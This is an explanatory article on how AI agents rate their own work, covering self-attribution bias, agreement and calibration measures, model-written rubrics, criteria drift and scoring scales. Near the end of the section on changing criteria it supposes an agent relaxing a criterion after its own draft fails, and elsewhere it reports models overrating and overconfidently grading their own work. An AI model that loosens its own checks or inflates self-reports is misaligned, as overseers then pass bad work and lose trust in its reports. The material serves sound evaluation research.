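# How AI agents judge the quality of their own work

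## What is self-assessment, and how is it compared with outside judgement?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, usually with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A self-assessment is a judgement of the quality or success of a piece of work, made by the same model that produced it. Suppose a housing charity asks an agent for a report on why rents rose in a mid-sized city. The agent searches the web, reads about forty pages and writes a ten-page report. A member of staff then asks it to rate the report out of 10, without giving any criteria. The agent gives it an 8 and says that the sourcing is solid but the part on new construction is a little thin.

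The reply doesn't show all the steps behind that 8. The agent has to choose which qualities matter in a rent report, weigh them against each other, decide what separates an 8 from a 6, and compare its own report with that standard. A housing economist could follow the same steps and give the report a 5.

Each of the qualities is a criterion. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) treats a criterion as having a name, a description and a scale. For the rent report, one criterion might be "accuracy", described as "the figures match the cited sources" and scored from 1 to 5. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with a scale and a weight for each. The charity supplied no rubric, so the agent uses inferred criteria, which it works out for itself.

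Outside judgement comes from people, judges and verifiers. A judge is a model that grades work, and a separate judge is either a different model or a separate instance that does only the grading. A verifier is an outside check with a definite answer, such as a test suite for code or a proof checker for mathematics. A program could verify that the links in the rent report open, but not that the report explains the rents.

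The same difficulty comes up in the middle of a job. While writing, the agent may decide it needs a table of building permits by year, compile one, and judge it good enough to use. Nobody at the charity asked for the table, so nobody wrote criteria for it. The term "generated tasks" covers both open-ended products, such as essays, designs and research reports, and the subtasks an agent invents while producing them.

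### Three distances from the work

An agent can rate its work in the reply that contains it, later in the same conversation, or in a fresh context, which is a new conversation that contains the work but not the history of producing it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared all three. In the same-turn condition, the model wrote the work and the score in a single response. In the previous-turn condition, the work appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the fresh context, the user's message contained the work, by default as an unlabelled solution, so nothing in the layout suggested that the model had written it.

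The distance affects what information the agent has. Later in the same conversation, the agent that wrote the rent report still has its search history, which shows that it never opened the city's own housing statistics. In a fresh context it has only what a reader has, unless somebody gives it more. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, for example, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave a reviewing agent the task description, a software patch and read-only access to the code. The reviewer ran on the same model as the agent that had written the patch. Such a review is a borderline case. It is self-assessment because the same model did the work, but it also comes from a separate judge because that instance only grades.

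The score for the same work can also change with the judge's distance from it. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate work more favourably when it appears in the conversation as the model's own earlier turn. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* defines self-preference, a different tendency, as scoring one's own outputs above others that people consider equally good.

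### What agents use it for

Agents most commonly use self-assessment to decide when to stop. An agent keeps revising a draft until it judges the draft good enough to hand over. Agents also score several drafts to choose one, and report on their own results to whoever set the task. Developers can use the scores as rewards in training, so that the model learns to produce whatever scored well.

Some of these decisions have consequences before any person looks at the work. Khullar and colleagues give the examples of coding agents that review their own pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) and assistants that decide whether their own next action is safe. Kaddour and colleagues describe an agent's verdict on its own finished work as the default wherever no ground-truth check exists. A team could automatically accept work to which the agent gives a high estimate and send the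 rest to human reviewers, but bad work would get through if the estimates were poorly calibrated.

Low cost is a large part of the appeal of using models as judges. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on which of two chatbot answers was better. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected roughly 541,000 judgements from 21 models in five weeks. An agent's rating of its own report costs even less, since the agent is already running.

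Open-ended work also has no answer key. Zheng and colleagues found it extremely hard to devise a rule-based program that could grade answers to open-ended questions, and older metrics, which count how closely a text resembles a reference answer, did not work either. A model can at least produce a grade, but the grade may not be reliable, so developers who need dependable grades tend to write down criteria. In a 2026 account of long-running coding agents, an engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, paired an agent that generates work with one that evaluates it. To get reliable grades for something as subjective as visual design, the engineer first had to develop criteria for the evaluator.

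### Where the practice came from

Current practice grew out of work from 2022 and 2023, on models that have since been superseded. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model criticise its own answers to harmful requests. In each round they drew a principle from a written list of about ten, asked the model how its answer fell short of that principle, and asked for a rewrite. They then trained a model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers against the principles. They used its choices, together with human ratings of helpfulness, to train a preference model that supplied the reward for further training. Self-Refine, a method from 2023, requires no training. One model writes a draft, gives itself feedback and rewrites the draft, and it can repeat the cycle.

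Also in 2023, Zheng and colleagues argued for using models to judge other models' work. They built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from travel writing to mathematics, and had GPT-4, then a leading model, grade the answers. In one prompt, they asked for a rating from 1 to 10 and told the judge to consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail", but did not define or weight these qualities. The charity asks its agent the same kind of question about the agent's own work, without listing any qualities to consider.

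### Comparing two sets of scores

To find out whether the charity should believe the 8, somebody needs outside scores, preferably for many reports, and a way to set them beside the agent's. The usual first step is a correlation. Pearson's correlation takes each score's distance from its own rater's average and asks whether the two sets of distances rise and fall together:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

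Here x and y are the two raters' scores for the same item, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. A value of 1 means the scores lie on a straight rising line, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Spearman's correlation is the same calculation applied to the scores' ranks.

Because the formula subtracts each rater's average, it cannot detect that one rater is more generous than the other. Take three drafts on a five-point scale:

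| Draft | People's score | Agent's score | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 1 |

People's scores differ from their average by −1, 0 and 1, and the agent's scores differ from their own average by −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The numerator and denominator are both 1, so the correlation is exactly 1, even though the agent overrated every draft, by 1.5 points on average.

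How much that matters depends on what the score is for. If the agent only has to choose the best draft, it chooses C, as people would. If it has to decide whether a draft is finished and the pass mark is 3.5, it passes all three, while people would pass only one. Correlations can't show a constant offset, so *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports them alongside the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between two raters' scores. This measure ignores the direction of the gap, so measuring inflation also requires the plain average difference, as in the table.

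Percentage agreement is a simpler measure, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be high just because the raters would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. At the pass mark of 3.5, the agent passes all three drafts and the people pass one, so pₒ is one third. Because the agent passes everything, pₑ is also one third, and kappa is 0, even though the same three pairs of scores are perfectly correlated.

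Correcting for chance makes a well-known result look weaker. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons when ties were excluded, against 50% for a random judge. With ties included, agreement was 66%, against 33% at random. If those random rates are used as pₑ, kappa is about 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them. Norman and colleagues, testing much newer judges, likewise found that "85% agreement" on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance alone probably doesn't explain that whole drop, because their percentages exclude comparisons that people called a tie, while the kappa probably includes them. On the conventional scale, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 counts as "moderate" agreement.

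A judge can also be acceptable by correlation but not by kappa. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) had 54 models grade answers against a reference answer, which human annotators could also see. Thirty-six models reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human consensus, but only 27 of those also had kappas in or above the range of typical human annotators, whose average kappa with one another was 0.80.

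### When the score is a probability

Sometimes the agent estimates its chance of success instead of giving a mark, and a verifier later determines whether the work succeeded. This requires separate measures of two properties, and Kaddour and colleagues apply both to coding agents.

Discrimination is how well the scores separate good work from bad. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Suppose an agent gives scores of 0.9 and 0.6 to two tasks that succeed, and 0.7 and 0.3 to two that fail. The success has the higher score in three of the four possible success-failure pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

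Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match the actual success rate. To compute the expected calibration error, one sorts the predictions into bands, then averages the gap between the mean prediction and the success rate in each band, weighted by the number of tasks. Overconfidence is the average prediction minus the overall success rate. An agent can have a large calibration error and still show no overconfidence. For example, an agent that predicts 90% for ten tasks and succeeds on seven, then predicts 30% for ten more and succeeds on five, has a calibration error of 20 points. Its overconfidence is zero because its predictions were 20 points too high in the first group and 20 points too low in the second.

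Good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination either. An agent that succeeds half the time and assigns every task a 50% chance of success is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help anyone decide which work to check. Poor calibration is easier to repair when discrimination is good. If an agent assigns 95% to every success and 85% to every failure, its estimates for the failures are far too high, but a cut-off at 90% still separates the two without error.

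### Which outside judgement?

All these measures take the outside score as the standard, so the results depend on which outside score is used. Norman and colleagues tested their 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels record which answer people preferred, and on JudgeBench, where they record which answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.49 with the preference labels and 0.88 with the correctness labels. Agreement with a verifier is therefore weak evidence of agreement with people's preferences, and vice versa.

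People also differ from one another systematically. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had a model score 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated on the same four criteria. The model's scores correlated 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' ratings were not random, since each one's correlated at about 0.62 with those of the other crowdworkers. A weak model doesn't explain the gap either, because the experts' scores predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the model's did. Moving from the smallest model tested to one 64 times its size also raised agreement with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, while agreement with the crowdworkers stayed near zero.

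It is only partly clear what the two panels were responding to. The experts' ratings varied with the system that wrote the summary, while the crowd's varied mainly with the news article being summarized. Unlike the crowd, the experts also rated in two rounds and could see each other's first scores in the second. Narayanan could not separate these explanations with a single dataset, and does not claim that either panel was right.

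## How does an agent decide what counts as good when nobody tells it?

Narayanan's two panels rated the same summaries on the same four criteria and hardly agreed. Nobody has even given the housing charity's agent criteria for the rent report. It can read the report and score it on overall impression. It can write a rubric from the task description and score the report against that. If it has several drafts, or examples of good and bad reports, it can look for what separates the better ones from the worse. It can also try to work out what the charity wants from the wording of the request, the files it has access to, or a comment on earlier work.

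An agent may mix these methods, and you can't tell from its score of 8 which ones it used. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers told a model to use one method at a time, usually to judge text that another system had written.

### Giving an overall impression

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, tested how much worse a judge does when it is told only to rate "quality". They used eight datasets of text that people had already rated on 34 criteria, including fluency, empathy and logical correctness. Their simplest prompt asked the judge to rate the quality of a response from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good). A more specific prompt named the criterion, such as "logicality", without defining it. The most detailed prompt also defined the criterion and described each score. For logicality, a score of 1 meant a story "full of absurd things".

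They also tried a method with no prompt at all, which was to score each text by its perplexity. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each token a probability, given the task and everything before that token. For a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | task and earlier tokens)]

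Suppose an answer has four tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. Using perplexity as a quality score means treating low perplexity as good, although the calculation includes no measure of quality or any other criterion.

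The table gives the average correlation with human ratings for five of the judges. The study has no perplexity figure for GPT-4 Turbo.

| Judge | Perplexity | "Quality" only | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
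| Mistral | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Naming the criterion raised GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with human ratings by 0.054, and the full rubric added only another 0.001. Even the first gain may overstate how much the model's judgment was lacking, because the human raters had scored a particular criterion, and a model asked only about "quality" was rating something slightly different.

The full rubric helped much more on some kinds of work than on others. On a set of human conversations, it raised the average correlation only from 0.421 to 0.426. On one set of stories, the correlation rose from 0.193 to 0.340, and on step-by-step reasoning problems from 0.294 to 0.392. In the longer preprint of the study, Murugadoss and colleagues report that the full rubric helped most on criteria about engaging the reader, such as surprise and empathy. A judge seems to need little instruction to assess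 ordinary prose quality, but more to assess anything unusual.

Perplexity did best on criteria about how a text presents its content, where it correlated 0.51 with human ratings, against 0.44 for prompting. For one of these criteria, harmlessness, perplexity's correlation was 1.00, which is hard to believe. Across the other six that the preprint lists individually, perplexity averages 0.47 and the three prompts average between 0.42 and 0.45, so its advantage is smaller without harmlessness. Perplexity loses this advantage on criteria that depend on the facts. For groundedness in the conversation data, Llama 3 70B's perplexity correlated 0.08 with human ratings, while its prompted scores correlated about 0.30.

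This is partly reassuring for an agent without a rubric. The model already has a rough sense of good writing that overlaps with people's, and a written definition of "fluent" would add little. But if perplexity alone can match prompted scores on prose quality, some of that overlap may be a preference for familiar text, a concern Murugadoss and colleagues raise themselves. The same model wrote the rent report and is judging it, so the wording will probably seem familiar whether or not it is good.

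An overall impression of an answer is also weak evidence that its reasoning is sound. When models graded logical correctness, GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.68 with people's, and Llama 3 70B's only 0.34. Every judge except GPT-4 mostly gave high scores, even to illogical answers that people had marked down. Murugadoss and colleagues suggest that a judge has to be able to solve a task before it can grade a solution. These judges are all old now. Stronger models should recognise more errors, but an agent would still struggle to judge work that it couldn't do.

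### Writing a rubric from the task description

An agent can make its standard explicit by writing criteria before it scores anything. Siro and colleagues studied this with a two-stage procedure called GER-Eval. In the first stage, a model reads a task description and writes a set of criteria, each with a short scoring instruction. In the second, it applies each criterion to a set of texts, writing out its reasoning and then a score.

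The first stage had three versions. The model saw either the task description alone, the description with sample inputs (such as a news article or the earlier turns of a dialogue), or the description with sample inputs and two outputs, one that people had rated highly and one they had rated poorly. Five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) wrote criteria for four datasets: replies in open-ended dialogue (USR), answers to users' instructions (HelpSteer2), summaries of news articles (SummEval) and summaries of biomedical papers (SumPubMed).

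From the task description alone, the models wrote between 5.2 and 6.2 criteria per dataset on average. Siro and colleagues removed repeats and then checked how many of the remaining criteria corresponded to one that the dataset's human raters had used:

| Model | Task description only | With sample inputs | With a good and a bad output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 80% | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 59% | 76% |
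| Llama 3.3 | 73% | 75% | 94% |
| Mixtral | 92% | 61% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 | 67% | 77% | 65% |

The people who designed the datasets would therefore recognise most of the criteria the models listed. But the percentages don't show how many human criteria the models missed, and a model could reach 100% by listing a single obvious one. The datasets are also public, and three date from 2020 and 2021, so the human criteria may have been in the models' training data. The match was weaker on specialised work. For biomedical summaries, which human raters scored on readability, coherence, redundancy and informativeness, GPT-4o listed accuracy and use of terminology but also "engagement".

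Siro and colleagues tested how consistently the models applied a set of criteria by having them score the same texts twice, with and without worked examples in the prompt. They did this for both the models' own criteria and the human ones. They also compared the models' scores on the human criteria with people's ratings. The table gives the range of correlations across the five models.

| Dataset | Model with itself, own criteria | Model with itself, human criteria | Model with people, human criteria |
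|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 0.57 to 0.89 | 0.89 to 0.95 | 0.77 to 0.82 |
| Instructions | 0.62 to 0.95 | 0.72 to 0.88 | 0.31 to 0.65 |
| News summaries | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.53 to 0.82 | 0.24 to 0.58 |
| Biomedical summaries | 0.25 to 0.71 | 0.24 to 0.76 | −0.09 to 0.30 |

With the human criteria, every model on every dataset reproduced its own scores more closely than it matched people's. An agent that gives the rent report an 8 twice has shown a stable standard, but that standard could still be wrong. Siro and colleagues describe agreement with people as 0.8 to 0.9 on both dialogue and instructions, but their detailed figures come close to that only on dialogue. They also argue that models interpret their own criteria better than human ones. The self-consistency figures don't clearly support this, since all five models scored dialogue more consistently with the human criteria.

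Models may also interpret the same criterion differently. When the other four models scored biomedical summaries on GPT-4o's "accuracy" criterion, their scores had correlations between −0.15 and 0.20 with GPT-4o's. Agreement was much higher on its "coherence" criterion for dialogue, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.80. A separate judge that uses the agent's rubric may therefore apply a different standard than the agent does.

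The charity most needs to know whether scores on criteria the models wrote themselves agree with people's opinions. The study could not show this, because people had rated the texts only on human criteria. The models date from 2024, and they graded texts they had not written.

### What model-written rubrics leave out

Criteria with the same name can also differ in substance. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) collected criteria from five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten lay people and five models for requests about nutrition and algebra. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian required cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily limit for added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value for fibre and for protein. A model's criterion was that the explanation should include a detailed assessment of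 the added sugars and their potential impact. Both criteria address sugar, but only the dietitian's could be used to distinguish a good recommendation from a bad one. The models' criteria generally stayed close to the wording of the request.

Newer work has found the same weakness. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared model-written rubrics with human ones on health questions and research tasks. Models that wrote rubrics from the task alone captured some of the general intent but missed the finer criteria, including the clinical ones. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) describes a model that guessed the wrong purpose when writing a rubric for students' short answers. The human rubric counted the scientific questions each student raised and looked for variation among them. The model's rubric instead used sensible criteria for a biology answer, rewarding depth of understanding and the mention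 of particular biological concepts.

Judges can be much less accurate when they use rubrics written by models instead of people. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes a benchmark in which judges had to choose the better answer in each of 1,147 difficult pairs. Replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved their accuracy by 27% on average. The model-written rubrics tended to emphasize format and length, and neglected unstated constraints such as whether the task was feasible. Giving the models more computation didn't close the gap.

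Human rubrics helped a lot here but little in Murugadoss and colleagues' study, probably because the two kinds of rubric contain different information. A scale on which a 3 means that a story "roughly makes sense" gives a capable model almost no new information, whereas a limit on added sugar gives it something to check that it may otherwise have missed. The 1,147 pairs were also chosen for their difficulty, so the gain on ordinary work is likely to be smaller.

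People who build software with these models are often happy with the criteria a model suggests. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024), nine practitioners used a tool that proposed criteria for checking a model's output, and eight said the suggestions reflected what they wanted. They usually deleted some and added one or two of their own. In a separate test on product descriptions, a fully automatic method produced nine checks that caught 49% of the bad outputs, while four checks based on criteria a person had selected caught 73%, with the same rate of false alarms. On medical records, however, the two methods caught the same share of bad outputs.

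### Comparing better work with worse

A pair of examples can reveal a quality that the task description omits. If the charity supplied one report it liked and one it rejected, the agent could look for what the rejected one lacked and make that a criterion.

In GER-Eval, examples of this kind raised the share of Llama's criteria with a human counterpart from 73% to 94%, but lowered GPT-4o's from 86% to 68%. The average across the five models hardly changed, going from 78% to 77%. Siro and colleagues found that examples led the models to write criteria more specific to the task. Specific criteria are less likely to have a counterpart on a short human list, so a lower share doesn't necessarily mean a worse rubric.

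Siro and colleagues used human ratings to identify good and bad outputs. An agent comparing two of its own drafts has no such ratings. To learn criteria from the differences between the drafts, it must first decide which one is better, but it needs those criteria to make that decision.

Another risk of choosing criteria after looking at finished work is that they may only describe what the work already contains. Szymanski and colleagues had experts, lay people and models write criteria from the request alone, then revise or add to them after reading three model-written answers. Experts and lay people often added criteria because something in the answers was wrong or missing. When one answer recommended potentially harmful diets, a dietitian added a rule excluding the paleo diet and carb cycling, which the models had not flagged. The models' new criteria mostly described what was already in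 the answers. One model required an explanation of how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted the term left out.

Experts also began to ask for bulleted lists and an encouraging tone after seeing answers that had them, but they criticized the answers too, which the models rarely did. An agent that derives its criteria from its own rent report could require a section on building permits because the report has one, and miss that the report leaves out wages. Szymanski and colleagues used 2024 models with deliberately simple prompts, so current models with better instructions may do better. Developers can also set the rubric before the work starts, sometimes training the rubric-writer against real outcomes, or write the criteria by hand, as the Anthropic engineer did for visual design.

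### Working out what a request leaves unsaid

Users leave some requirements out of the task description because they seem too obvious to mention. The charity, for example, would expect the report not to name tenants from its case files. An agent that looks for criteria only in the wording of the request will miss these requirements.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested how often agents meet requirements of this kind. They wrote 205 scenarios set on a simulated iPhone, in which a simple request had a less simple correct solution. The agent could discover what was needed by inspecting the phone's apps and settings. The requirements fell into four groups:

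- Unstated goals: silencing the phone during a medical appointment may call for an exception for emergency contacts.
- Irreversible harm: a request to delete old documents to free up space doesn't extend to active projects or files without a backup.
- Privacy: before forwarding an email thread to a new vendor, the agent should remove internal comments about pricing.
- Accessibility: if a user with a vision impairment wants help with video calls, the agent should also turn on larger fonts and voice guidance.

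In one scenario, the user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so they can share a podcast, one earbud each. Connecting the AirPods fulfils the literal request, but the phone is set to stereo with the balance far to the right, so the two listeners would not hear the same thing. The agent also has to turn on mono audio, centre the balance, and restart the podcast, which pauses when the phone switches to mono. A second model checked the agent's actions and the final settings against a list of such requirements.

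The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every condition in 48.3% of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 39.5%, Gemini 3 Pro in 38.5%, and the weakest model, a small open one, in 4.9%. Failures were often partial, since GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the conditions in an average scenario. Extra reasoning time added about 1.5 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 and nothing for the others tested.

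Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 of the partial failures in which the agent could have found the missing information. Some agents acted without first checking the calendar or the current settings. Others turned on the main feature but left out a setting it depended on, or made a permanent change when the user needed a temporary one. Much of the trouble thus came from agents not looking for the information they needed to decide what counted as good.

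The 48.3% doesn't estimate how agents do on everyday requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, and they didn't let agents ask the user questions. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested. The experiment measured what agents did, not how they rated the result, but an agent that never discovers the balance setting is unlikely to mark itself down for leaving it unchanged.

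### Learning from one comment and one score

An agent can learn from feedback on earlier work what a request leaves out. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how much an agent can learn from a single piece of feedback. The agents used small models to do office work and AI research tasks, such as checking whether a paper's claims matched its code. An agent attempted each task once and received one score between 0 and 1, with a written comment.

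The method then works as follows:

1. The agent makes seven more attempts at the same task in private copies of the original workspace, without seeing the feedback.
2. A copy of the original model, which training never changes, reads the task, the first attempt, the comment and the score. It writes a rubric of 4 to 12 criteria, each with a clear pass condition.
3. Another unchanged copy scores each new attempt against the rubric, again without seeing the feedback. It does this three times, and the median becomes the score.

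The instructions for writing the rubric tell the model to use the comment as evidence but also to cover the rest of the task. Otherwise the rubric might check only the faults the user mentioned.

Tan and colleagues tested the rubrics on 100 research tasks by comparing the model's ranking of the seven new attempts with the ranking from the user's hidden rubric. The correlation averaged 0.816 when the model had the feedback and 0.677 when it wrote the rubric from the task alone. Deliberately false feedback gave 0.672, about the same as no feedback. The attempt that the model scored highest earned 50.2 points out of 100 on the user's rubric with the feedback and 44.1 without it, compared with an average of 29.9 for a random choice and 60.1 for the best available attempt. A rubric from the task alone therefore achieved just under half of the possible improvement over a random choice, and one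 comment and score raised this to about two thirds.

In one example from Tan and colleagues, the feedback changed what the rubric measured. The task was to report whether a code repository implemented a method as the paper described it. Working from the task alone, the model wrote a rubric that required the code to have the paper's settings, so an attempt could lose credit for correctly reporting a mismatch. After reading the feedback, it wrote a rubric that rewarded an accurate comparison, whether or not the code matched. The rubric's correlation with the user's ranking rose from −0.50 to 0.92. Tan and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, and the average gain was much smaller.

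They used the scores as training rewards, and the agent's average on 200 unseen research tasks rose from 21.3 to 41.2. It reached 37.4 with rubrics written from the task alone, so most of the improvement didn't require the user's comment. The comment could also mislead the model, which in one case accepted a false claim that the lowest average should rank first, although the task required the opposite. In another case, the rubric left out a false instruction to change the file format because the task clearly specified a different one.

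The user throughout was a larger language model with a fixed rubric that the agent never saw. Its comments reflected a complete and settled standard, which the agent could in principle work out from them, but a staff member at the charity may not have such a standard.

### When people's criteria change

The nine practitioners in Shankar and colleagues' study started with criteria and then changed them while grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. The participants graded a model's attempts to pick out and describe up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two of them began by rejecting any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require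 only that most of the items be proper nouns.

The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to start grading to find out what those criteria were. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one of them said. Another gave bad grades to some outputs they didn't think were bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. An agent that learned from those grades would have inferred a rule that the grader no longer held.

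People can mean different things even when they word a criterion the same way. All nine participants had a criterion against hashtags in the output. One meant that the model should ignore any name that appeared as a hashtag, so "#Nike" would produce nothing. Another wanted "Nike" in the output without the symbol. The tool gave both the same automatic check for the hashtag character, and the results matched only the second participant's grades.

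The study was small, and each session lasted just over an hour, so it can't show how far criteria drift over weeks of real work. Szymanski and colleagues also observed drift, but their results suggest that it affects some criteria more than others. The dietitians and teachers set detailed requirements from their professional knowledge before seeing any answers. Afterwards, they were more likely to add criteria about formatting and readability, or to correct particular mistakes. A housing economist could probably say in advance that the rent report must adjust for inflation, but might not know until reading it whether ten pages is too long.

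An agent that infers its criteria before anyone has read the report may therefore be trying to meet a standard the charity has only partly formed. It could revise its rubric along the way, as people do. But the two participants who relaxed their rule from "all" to "most" were entitled to do so because the standard was their own. If the agent relaxes a criterion after seeing its own draft fail it, the draft's score will rise even if the charity would have rejected the change.

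## How does an agent turn a judgement into a score?

Once an agent has criteria, it still has to turn an opinion such as "the sourcing is solid but the part on new construction is thin" into a number. There are five common ways to do this, each with its own faults. Some require a rubric, a second draft or access to the model's internal probabilities.

### Writing the number directly

The charity's agent simply wrote an 8. This method needs only a prompt and works with any model. But a model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has assigned. The score is also a token, so the same agent may write a 7 next time.

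Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, measured how often a judge gives the same response different scores. They had 12 judges score responses to 5,000 prompts, ten times per response. The most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40% to 50% of the time. A developer can make the model always give its most likely score, but that only hides cases where another score was nearly as likely.

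Averages over many items are steadier than single scores. For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini scored 200 items per task ten times. The uncertainty in the averages was small, though still about as large as the gap between neighbouring models in the ranking. The charity has only one report and one score, so it can't average over items.

Written scores also bunch together, which produces many ties. On a scale of 1 to 10, Girrbach and colleagues' judges mostly gave 7, 8 or 9, and some averaged between 7 and 8 even on responses that GPT-4 had rejected in favour of another. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama 70B scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs, tied in 42.5% and got the order wrong in 7.4%. A scale of 1 to 10 cut the ties to 27.1%, but wrong orderings rose to 11.7%, so some of the finer distinctions were noise.

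The scores bunch in the same way when a model grades its own answers. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini answer 2,284 questions and then grade its answers from 0 to 5. It gave itself full marks 78.9% of the time. Many of the questions were in mathematics and science, and many of those answers were probably correct. But full marks are harder to justify on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 demanding open-ended requests, and its average there was still equivalent to 97.4 out of 100.

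Some models grade more generously than others, so an 8 from one may correspond to a 6 from another. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), Qwen models grading solutions to research-level mathematics mostly gave scores near 10, while GPT-OSS models used most of the scale. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that five judges graded student essays too harshly. Each put at most 9.3% of its grades for any trait in levels 4 and 5, compared with 36.3% of the reference grades.

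### Changing the scale

Kim and colleagues also changed the scale while keeping the answers, instructions and judge the same. Across 12 other scales, 14.2% of scores differed from those on the 0-to-5 scale by more than 10 points out of 100, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. Some of this is probably ordinary variation between runs. Differences of more than 10 points were more common on tasks that call for judgement, such as writing (19.9%), than on tasks with checkable answers (11.8%).

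Scores may change with the scale because the model seems to favour familiar round numbers near the top, wherever the scale ends. When Kim and colleagues used a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini most often wrote 7.0, which is only 80% of the way up. They then added an instruction to give the maximum to any fully correct or excellent answer. The share of scores that differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0-to-5 scale fell from 64.8% to 3.2% on a set of mathematics problems, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard. This may be because "excellent" is less clearly defined for an essay than "fully correct" is for a mathematics problem.

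Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for the scale on which models and people agree best. Twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues compared the two groups' averages with an intraclass correlation, which, unlike Pearson's, falls when one group gives higher scores than the other. Agreement was 0.853 on the scale of 0 to 5, 0.840 on 0 to 100 and 0.805 on 0 to 10, which is the closest of the three to the scale the charity used. The differences are small, and on MT-Bench's open-ended questions agreement was highest on 0 to 10. The models were also less consistent from one scale to another on those questions (0.74) than on moral dilemmas (0.96).

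### Averaging over the possible scores

A written 4 doesn't show whether the model almost wrote a 5. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, recovered this information from the model's token probabilities. At the point where the model would write its score, they took the probability of each possible score and calculated the expected score:

score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

If the model assigns a draft probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for scores of 3, 4 and 5, the expected score is 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2. For another draft, the probabilities might be 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which give 4.0. If the model wrote a single score for each draft, it would most likely write 4 for both, but their expected scores differ.

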